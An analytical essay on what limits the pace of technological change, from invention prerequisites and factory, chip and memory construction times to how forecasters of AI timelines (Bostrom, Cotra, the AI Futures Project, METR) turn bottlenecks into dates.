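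Price's model is compatible with the idea that prerequisites matter, because his apples still have to be ripe. But nobody would reach for about 368 of the thousand apples, so the process that produces simultaneous discoveries would also leave more than a third of possible discoveries unmade. The model's fit doesn't prove that science works this way, since nobody can count missed discoveries.

The airplane is the standard example of an invention delayed by the lack of one component. George Cayley described the basic layout, with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion, in the first decade of the nineteenth century, but he knew he had no engine light enough. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with a gasoline engine that nobody could have built in Cayley's day. It produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds.

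A light engine was necessary, but it is less clear that it came last. Samuel Langley's airplane had an engine that weighed about as much as the Wrights' and was about four times as powerful, yet the airplane fell into the Potomac River twice in the months before they succeeded. The Wrights had spent years learning to steer gliders, and when they needed an engine, their mechanic built one in weeks. Cayley had lacked a suitable engine, but by 1903 a would-be aviator who had a good one was more likely to lack a way to control the airplane.

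### Inventions that came late

Other inventions arrived long after everything they needed was available. People have had wheels for more than five thousand years and suitcases for well over a century, but Bernard Sadow didn't apply for his patent on a wheeled suitcase until 1970. The upright version with a long handle came in the late 1980s. In 1733, John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let one weaver make wide cloth much faster. It used wood and cord, and people had been weaving for thousands of years. The 25-year wait for CRISPR gene editing was a shorter delay of the same kind.

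Defenders of the prerequisite theory can argue that something else was missing before the wheeled suitcase, and they are probably partly right. Earlier travelers had porters, and wheels are little use on rough streets and stairs. A wheeled suitcase became worth buying only when large numbers of people had to carry their own bags across big, smooth airports. But inventors had proposed wheeled luggage decades before Sadow, and department stores at first turned his version down. If we count every change of attitude as a prerequisite, the theory fits any date and can no longer predict one.

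It is better to add a term to the formula:

arrival = date of the last prerequisite + time until somebody makes the invention and gets others to take it up

The wait after the last prerequisite arrives can be short when many people are looking for the same thing, as with the telephone, and very long when hardly anyone is. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody will think of an invention and pursue it, the average wait is 50 years. A forecast based only on when the prerequisites arrive therefore gives only the earliest possible date.

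More researchers would shorten the second part but not the first. In Price's orchard, doubling the number of people reduces the share of untouched apples from 37% to 14%, and ten times as many people would leave almost none. Automated researchers might therefore make a burst of discoveries whose prerequisites have long been in place. After that, they would mostly duplicate one another's discoveries until somebody built a new instrument or collected new data.

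## Construction, supply and adoption

A technology with a working design can still be years from having much effect. Companies have to build factories to make it and find the parts and electricity those factories need, and customers have to change how they work to use it. If automated research made designs very easy to produce, the pace of progress would depend on these later steps.

### How long things take to build

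Car factories are a good guide to robot factories because both assemble similar parts. Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think a robot factory in China could open in six to nine months if money were not a constraint. Most Western countries would need two years or more, though an American carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months.

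Power and chips take longer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put the lead time for a new power station or high-tech factory at one to three years, excluding permit delays. Connecting a power station to the grid can take longer than building it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a connection to operating commercially, up from less than two years in 2008. In 2025, S&P Global reported waits of up to seven years for large gas turbines.

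The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The largest projects take longer. Samsung and SK hynix, the two big Korean memory chip makers, will need about a decade of continuous work to bring their new sites at Gwangju and Jeolla fully online, according to Saleem (2026), in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*.

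### Machines that make machines

New factories can help build more factories, so industrial output can grow exponentially, but construction time limits how fast. Suppose each year a country's existing factories supply everything needed to start an equal number of new ones. If a new factory takes a year to open, the number of factories doubles every year. If it takes longer, the number grows more slowly, because unfinished factories can't help build the next ones.

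| Time to open a new factory | First doubling | Doubling time once growth is steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 years | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 3.8 years |

The first doubling takes as long as the first factories take to build. After that, some factories open every year, so the stock doubles in less time than it takes to build one. Better designs would speed up the doubling only if they made factories quicker to build or more productive.

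MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could set off growth of this kind, which they call an industrial explosion. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit how many factories were worth building. In their example, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and owners use 75% of their factories to build more. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

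MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot could work about five times as many hours as an employee, so one that replaces workers on $50,000 a year might bring in $250,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months. Investors would want as many of these robots as they could get, but MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that manufacturing speed would limit supply at first.

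Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminum smelter, for example, needs certain amounts of electricity, ore and machining. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a set of industries could grow together by reinvesting their output.

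People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months. Avoiding fossil fuels would lengthen the fastest doubling time to closer to two years. Minerals would hardly slow growth at first, because mining is only about 1% of output.

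These rates apply to an economy that already has its robots. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation will take about four years to double and another two to double again. He expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

The tables also treat everything an industry makes as interchangeable, so they can miss a shortage of one product. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If ASML could not expand, robot makers might run out of chips even while the rest of the machinery industry had spare capacity.

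Denain and Rivière looked for shortages of this kind in robot parts. Manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most parts would not limit a big expansion. The world already makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The exception is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If every suitable reducer went into a humanoid, current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times the number made in 2025.

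Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly countries expanded production in emergencies. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output, which had been flat, grew more than fourfold a year, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If each robot did the work of five people, 10 million robots a year would add the equivalent of 50 million workers annually, or less than 2% of the world's workforce.

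This is slower than Binder's schedule. But Denain and Rivière deliberately left out robots that help to build robots, and they assumed that ordinary people would manage the expansion. Robots can't contribute much to construction until there are a great many, so the first few years would probably be closer to the lower estimate. After that, the argument for much faster growth becomes stronger.

Robots may also be unable to do some tasks, which are the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task is high-voltage electrical work, an accountant would need years of training first.

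Governments might refuse to allow such rapid construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that if any one country permitted it, that country would soon have most of the world's industry. The time this would take depends on how fast its output doubled. A country with 1% of the world's industry that doubled its output every two and a half years, while everyone else stood still, would take about 17 years to match the rest of the world combined. If its output doubled every year, it would take less than seven years. It would also need other countries to keep selling it the machines it couldn't make.

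### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centers need very fast memory beside each processor and large amounts of ordinary memory and storage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* explains that earlier limits on AI computing included electricity for data centers and packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. The limit then moved to the factories that make the processors and memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that fast memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

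Other commentators said in mid-2026 that electricity had replaced chips as the bottleneck. Both accounts can be true, since one company may have a finished, powered building and be waiting for memory, while another has chips in a warehouse and no grid connection.

The quickest way for AI companies to get more memory was to outbid other buyers. AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the world's capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip, according to IDC research described in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Phone makers have had to pay more for memory and make fewer phones. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to memory costs. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

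AI companies can get more memory by outbidding phone makers, but this doesn't increase the total supply and can't continue for long. If they already have half the capacity, taking the other half would only double their supply, and would leave none for new phones or laptops. The extra memory would support one more doubling of AI computing capacity, or about seven months of growth at the recent rate, unless AI systems came to need less memory.

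After that, more memory requires more factories. In June, SK hynix said it would spend about $710 billion on three Korean sites over the coming decades. It brought the schedule for one of them, at Yongin, forward by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet the demand from AI, according to *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026). Saleem reports that the company may have added only a sixth of its planned new capacity by 2028. The American manufacturer Micron raised its planned US investment to more than $250 billion through 2035, according to *Micron's US$250 billion memory push sharpens three-way race* (Hsiao, 2026). It announced this in July as it poured the first concrete at its site in New York State, almost four years after choosing the location.

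Gangwar reports that IDC expects the memory shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028, and that some industry sources expect it to last until 2029 or 2030. But Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* describes investors' worry that there will soon be too much memory. Long construction times make both outcomes possible. When prices are high, manufacturers start building, but supply hardly changes until the new factories open, perhaps at about the same time. Manufacturers that fear a glut will build more cautiously, which prolongs the shortage.

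### Why bottlenecks attract effort

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969) that inventors respond similarly when one part of a production process gets ahead of the others, turning their attention to the part that is holding it back. John Kay's flying shuttle let weavers work so fast that spinners could not make enough yarn for them. Inventors then improved spinning with the jenny, the water frame and the mule in the 1760s and 1770s. Yarn became plentiful, weaving became the slow step again, and Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785.

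Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" comes from military maps, where it means a section of the front that has fallen behind the advance on either side. In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes described how engineers identify the lagging part of a system and turn it into a problem they can solve. Edison's low-voltage direct current could serve customers only within about a mile of a power station, because sending it farther took too much copper. Other engineers solved this by building a different system, which used transformers to raise the voltage of alternating current so that it could travel long distances through thin wires. George Westinghouse's company had a commercial system running in 1886, four years after Edison opened his first station in New York.

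The same incentive should apply to whatever AI can't yet do. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that tasks that still need people could become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. So anyone who forecasts that a bottleneck will last for decades has to explain why people who could make a fortune by removing it will fail to do so.

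Some delays have a good explanation. The first successful spinning machines came about thirty years after Kay patented the flying shuttle, partly because weavers were slow to adopt it and partly because spinning machines were hard to invent. A delay can also come from a step that takes a fixed time, which more effort does little to shorten.

People can clear a bottleneck quickly if they can work around it or add capacity in small amounts. Manufacturers of small military drones, for example, started in workshops and expanded production to more than 2 million a year without large factories. Robot makers may be able to avoid part of the reducer shortage with better software, since the company Physical Intelligence has already done precise tasks with simple grippers. Reducers are also much easier to make than chips because their production doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think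 a surge in demand could plausibly raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold.

Memory makers have as much reason to expand, but they have to fill enormous clean rooms with specialized machines before a factory can produce anything. With more money they can build more factories at once, but they can't open the first one much sooner. AI developers may find it quicker to look for algorithms that need less memory, because they can install new software in existing data centers.

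### How factories adopted electricity

Even when a product is plentiful, buyers may need years to learn to use it well. The classic example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s.

Edison's first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. The big gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first stations. Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, similarly counts about fifty years from Edison's lighting experiments in the 1870s until electricity had transformed the economy.

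The delay came mainly from the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Because shafts and belts wasted power over long distances, owners crowded the machines around the shafts on several floors, even if this meant moving materials back and forth. Many of the first owners to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with one or more big motors and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some power but changed little about how the work was done.

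Giving each machine its own motor brought much larger gains. Owners could then put up light, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required. They could also stop one machine for repair without stopping the others.

To get all of this, an owner usually had to build a new plant, and it rarely made sense to scrap an old one that still worked. The first industries to electrify tended to be those that were growing fast and building new plants anyway. Factory architects and electrical engineers also needed experience with the new designs, and electricity had to become cheaper. By 1900 most owners were no longer waiting for better motors, so a better motor would have brought the productivity gains forward only a little.

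### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread in a similar way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They treat inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because people have to learn new skills and organizations have to change their procedures and rules. The delay is longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

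About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

AI improved greatly over the next year and a half, and in November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. But they still hold that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's abilities. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can check and its performance on open-ended tasks.

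This position already allows for rapid progress, so better test scores do not count against it. The relevant evidence is how quickly organizations change once they have very capable AI. If hospitals and insurers reorganized around such AI within a year or two, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would have been wrong about what determines the pace of change.

### Faster adoption

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies such as the personal computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, including more than half the population in some countries. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share was probably still below 10%.

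Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered this point. A personal computer was expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, so the two adoption rates are hard to compare. The number of weekly users is also a poor measure of how much work has changed. A factory owner who installed electric lights in 1890 used electricity every day but still ran the machines on steam.

Binder's better reply concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. A company could assign such an AI tasks as it would a skilled employee, so adoption would be more like hiring than building railways. He adds that a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

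The comparison with hiring is persuasive for office work, where an AI system can use the same documents and software as the person who did the job before. But factory owners also had an easy way to adopt electricity, which was to attach a big motor to their old shafts, and those who did this gained much less than those who rebuilt their factories. A few years of delay also matter a lot for predicting what will happen in the years after AGI arrives.

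A new software firm designed around AI may have nothing to rebuild, so it could take customers from established firms much faster than new factories replaced old ones. New firms in law or medicine would find this harder, because licensing and liability rules limit who can offer a service.

AI developers can use their own models as soon as the models work, without waiting for outside customers. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months. By contrast, American factories still got less than 5% of their power from electric motors 17 years after Edison's first stations opened. These figures measure different things, but adoption was far faster at Anthropic. AI could therefore transform AI research while most other organizations have hardly changed.

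Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold AI companies back by limiting their money. They buy chips with revenue from customers and capital from investors who expect that revenue to grow. If businesses took decades to find valuable uses for AI, AI companies might have to cut their chip orders, possibly just as the new memory factories were opening.

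## How bottlenecks are turned into dates

Getting from a bottleneck to a date takes further assumptions, and people who agree about the bottleneck often disagree about the assumptions. Knowing that a memory factory takes four years to build, for example, isn't enough to predict when AI will be able to do a scientist's job. Some forecasters extrapolate a single scarce input. Others multiply the chances of clearing each obstacle on a long list, or simulate the whole research process.

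### Extrapolating one scarce input

The simplest method is to pick the input that looks scarcest, estimate how much of it the technology needs, and work out when the current trend will supply that much. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), does this for computing power. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections each. If each connection carries 100 signals a second and each signal contains 5 bits, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a much lower figure of 10¹⁴ by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images.

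The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 could perform 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that the top speed would double every 12 or 18 months, so it would pass Moravec's figure for the brain between 2004 and 2008, and the higher figure in about 2015 or 2024. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, which is only ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years. Much of the method's appeal is that a very rough estimate of the requirement still gives a usable date.

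Supercomputers improved on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and another IBM machine, Summit, passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, but human-level AI didn't arrive in either year. For the software, Bostrom expected researchers to copy the brain's own learning rules, which he thought neuroscientists were close to knowing. He doubted that backpropagation would be enough, because it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but, in his words, "doesn't scale well". Companies have since used backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. Bostrom's conclusion that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century may still turn out to be right, but through backpropagation.

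Other forecasters who used the same method got widely different dates. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra produced a much more careful version, known as biological anchors. She estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, whereas Bostrom had estimated the computation needed to run one. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. The strangest, about 10⁴⁵ operations, was for the computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history. She then worked out when developers could afford that much effective compute, counting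 better algorithms as extra chips. Her central date was around 2050, which now looks about twenty years too late.

The main error in Cotra's model was in the growth rate, though her critics mostly attacked the anchors. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in his 2023 extension of her model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of how little compute newer programs needed to match an image-recognition network from 2012, which was an easy task by 2020. Algorithms improved much faster on the hardest tasks, where researchers still had more to discover.

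Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

| Requirement, compared with GPT-3 | Wait at 3.6-fold growth a year | Wait at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| A billion times | 16 years | 9 years |
| A trillion times | 22 years | 12 years |
| A quadrillion times | 27 years | 15 years |

A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by three to five years, while an error in the growth rate moves it by about ten. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

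Both forecasts assume that once there is enough computing power, everything else will soon follow. That assumption failed for Bostrom's hardware dates. It has worked much better for Cotra, who bet that researchers could keep using extra computation to make AI more capable with roughly the methods they already had. Yudkowsky objected that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better method before then that needed less computing power. So far they haven't needed one, because deep learning progressed faster than Cotra expected.

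### Multiplying the obstacles

A forecaster who doubts that clearing one bottleneck will clear the rest can list every condition that must be met. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for AI that could do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, a more demanding standard than AI that can do research. They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of meeting each by 2043 given that the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the probabilities.

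The right-hand column below changes three of their estimates, assuming engineers would have help with the later steps from AI that learns faster than people.

| Condition | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | If early success helps later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| The AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | 50% |
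| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | 80% |
| Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic and depression all fail to derail it | 38% | 38% |
| All of these | 0.4% | 3.3% |

The row on derailment combines five of their conditions. With the new estimates, which are only illustrative, the outcome is eight times as likely. If the first two conditions had already been met, its probability would be 1.7% with the original estimates and 14% with the new ones.

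Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that their percentages already allow for this, because each one assumes success at the previous steps. That is the right method in principle, but it is hard to do in one's head. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten obstacles a 60% chance of being cleared. If the obstacles are unrelated, the chance of clearing all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Now suppose AI research is equally likely to be generally easy, with researchers clearing each obstacle 90% of the time, or generally hard, with researchers clearing each 30% of the time. Each obstacle still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of clearing all ten is now half of 0.9¹⁰, or about 17%, because nearly all the successes happen when research is easy.

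A forecaster in the second situation should raise the estimate after every success. The chance of clearing the first obstacle is 60%. If each earlier obstacle has been cleared, the chance is 75% for the second, 84% for the third and 88% for the fourth, and it approaches 90% after that. Someone who pictures each obstacle separately will probably estimate about 60% every time, and so end up with an overall probability almost thirty times too low.

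A long list of conditions also tends to make the answer small, whatever its subject. Ten conditions at 80% each give 11%, even though each is likely on its own. Listing alternatives has the opposite effect. If someone lists ten routes to advanced AI, any of which would be enough, and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Both calculations assume that the items are independent.

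A war that delays chip production by five years prevents transformative AI by 2043 only if the AI would otherwise have arrived between 2038 and 2043. So the chance of derailment should be lower in scenarios where progress is otherwise fast.

### Simulating research that speeds itself up

Neither method adequately accounts for feedback, in which AI that clears one obstacle speeds up work on the rest. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, simulates this feedback directly. In that scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

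In the AI Futures Project's model, how fast an AI company's software improves depends on its labor, its computing power for experiments, and its research taste, or skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model's three main milestones are an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole programming staff; a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also replace its researchers; and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

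Once AI has automated coding, speeding it up further achieves little, because the company runs short of chips for experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment. So whether progress explodes on fixed hardware depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the median case of the December 2025 version, taste improved too slowly, so with better taste alone, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling took less time than the last.

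If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 20% longer than the last, the tenth takes 15 months. If each later one instead takes 30% less time than the last, as in the model behind *AI 2027*, the total time stays under ten months no matter how many doublings there are.

A simulation also shows how much each bottleneck contributes to the date. The older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the December 2025 version predicted one in December 2031, nearly five years later. Adding experiment compute, which the older model had left out, accounted for about one year of the difference. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added another year, and revised estimates of other quantities added a third. The remaining two years came from a lower estimate of the benefit of partly automated research, in part because the older model had ignored diminishing returns.

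The model still leaves out some bottlenecks. It assumes that progress on data keeps pace with algorithms, and Eli Lifland, a co-author, guessed that modeling data properly would make the predicted date a little later. It also leaves out AI speeding up chip design and manufacturing, which could make the last stages arrive sooner.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simpler calculation that needs only three numbers. It assumes that the extra speed programmers get from AI grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

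| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra speed | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times | 8 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 times | 5 months | September 2027 |

People had good reasons to disagree about the starting speed-up. A METR study had found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up in April. Choosing a different starting point within this range changes the date by less than two years. The calculation is therefore fairly robust if growth stays exponential, but there was at most a short run of data to support that assumption.

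### The update of November 2026

In August, the three forecasters' own median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Three months later, they changed their minds because of evidence from inside Anthropic.

METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It examined internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80%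 of it.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated METR's figures into a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7-fold (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to make new forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

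| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far AI has automated Anthropic's tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

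Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, previously gave even odds of this milestone before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on evidence from the same company over the same few months. Another problem is that the February date comes from a small, unusual set of simulations in which progress happened to be very fast. Relying on those simulations is the correct way to learn from surprising evidence if the model is right, but a result so unlikely under the model also suggests that the model may be wrong. In that case, nobody knows whether its fastest simulations are a good guide to the next year. Lifland and colleagues looked for the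 model's error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that the evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to arrive late often think AI will automate its own development and then get stuck for lack of data from other fields, where results are harder to check. METR's study doesn't address whether AI would get stuck in this way.

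He also thought chips might explain much of what METR had credited to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend by itself makes progress 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic would have had good reason to do this, since more productive researchers can make better use of chips. The objection is strong because if AI makes people faster and the company responds by giving them more chips, the two causes are hard to separate even in principle.

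Tadepalli also challenged the staff's own estimates of the speed-up, which had reached 12-fold by October. He calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Under the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This probably understates the total benefit of AI, because the comparison is with an earlier model rather than with no AI, but it is far below the staff's 12-fold estimate.

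Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark forecasts with the length of the tasks AI completes inside companies. At 80% reliability, the forecast lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. If task lengths keep doubling every 131 days, as they have on METR's tests since 2023, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 22 months. But Naam found that task lengths inside OpenAI were growing much more slowly than forecast, in which case the delay gets longer every month.

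Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned people to prepare both for its arrival and for a longer wait. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, since the update is a good reason to take 2027 seriously but a weaker one to treat it as the expected date.

### When the model is right and the date is still uncertain

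*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how precisely an error-free simulation could predict an intelligence explosion. In the paper's model, each new idea multiplies AI's capability by the same factor, and more capable AI finds ideas faster. The average rate of discovery is known, but each discovery comes at a random moment. Capability eventually becomes infinite, which the paper treats as the point where the model stops describing anything real.

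They chose values for illustration, with capability at first doubling about every four and a half months. Their formulas give the following.

| Improvement from each idea | Average time to the explosion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 2.3 months |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 16.4 months |

If progress consists of many small improvements, good and bad luck average out, so the date is quite predictable. If it depends on a few big ideas, most of the wait is for the first one or two, and nobody can know how long those will take.

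The uncertainty also stays proportional to the time remaining, so forecasts of the date get more precise in months but not in percentage terms. If each idea doubles capability, the explosion is at first 19 months away, give or take 7. By the time ideas arrive ten times as fast, it is 1.9 months away, give or take 0.7.

Nobody knows how strong the feedback is either. In this model the time to an explosion is roughly inversely proportional to an exponent that measures the feedback, so very weak feedback means a very long wait. If we ignore the random timing and assume the exponent is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the median wait is about 26 months. But there is an 11% chance that the wait exceeds ten years and a 1% chance that it exceeds a century, and the average wait is infinite. So even when an explosion is certain and probably close, a long delay is quite possible. Jones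 and Tonetti's simulations, in which explosive growth takes decades to become visible, are an example of such a long delay.

Telling acceleration from ordinary growth also takes time. If each idea brings a 10% improvement, an observer who accepts a 5% risk of error needs to see about 29 ideas, which takes about 11 of the 17 months. This assumes that the observer sees every idea as it happens and knows the original rate of discovery. Real observers see only papers, product launches and redacted reports, so they would probably need longer.

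Li and colleagues also show that any fixed delay between finding an idea and using it prevents capability from becoming infinite at a finite date. But with their values and a three-month delay, the number of doublings per year would still eventually grow almost fourfold every year.

### How earlier claims of a shortage turned out

Since at least the 1990s, people have predicted that various shortages would hold AI back, and some of those predictions were specific enough to check.

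In 2021 the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues released MATH, a test of problems from mathematics competitions. The best language models solved about 7% of them. Hendrycks and his colleagues extended the trend and calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to solve 40%. That was far too many to build, so they concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms. About a year later Google's Minerva solved 50% with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained it on mathematical texts, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. Hendrycks and his colleagues were right that increasing size alone was impractical, but the alternatives turned out to be easy to find.

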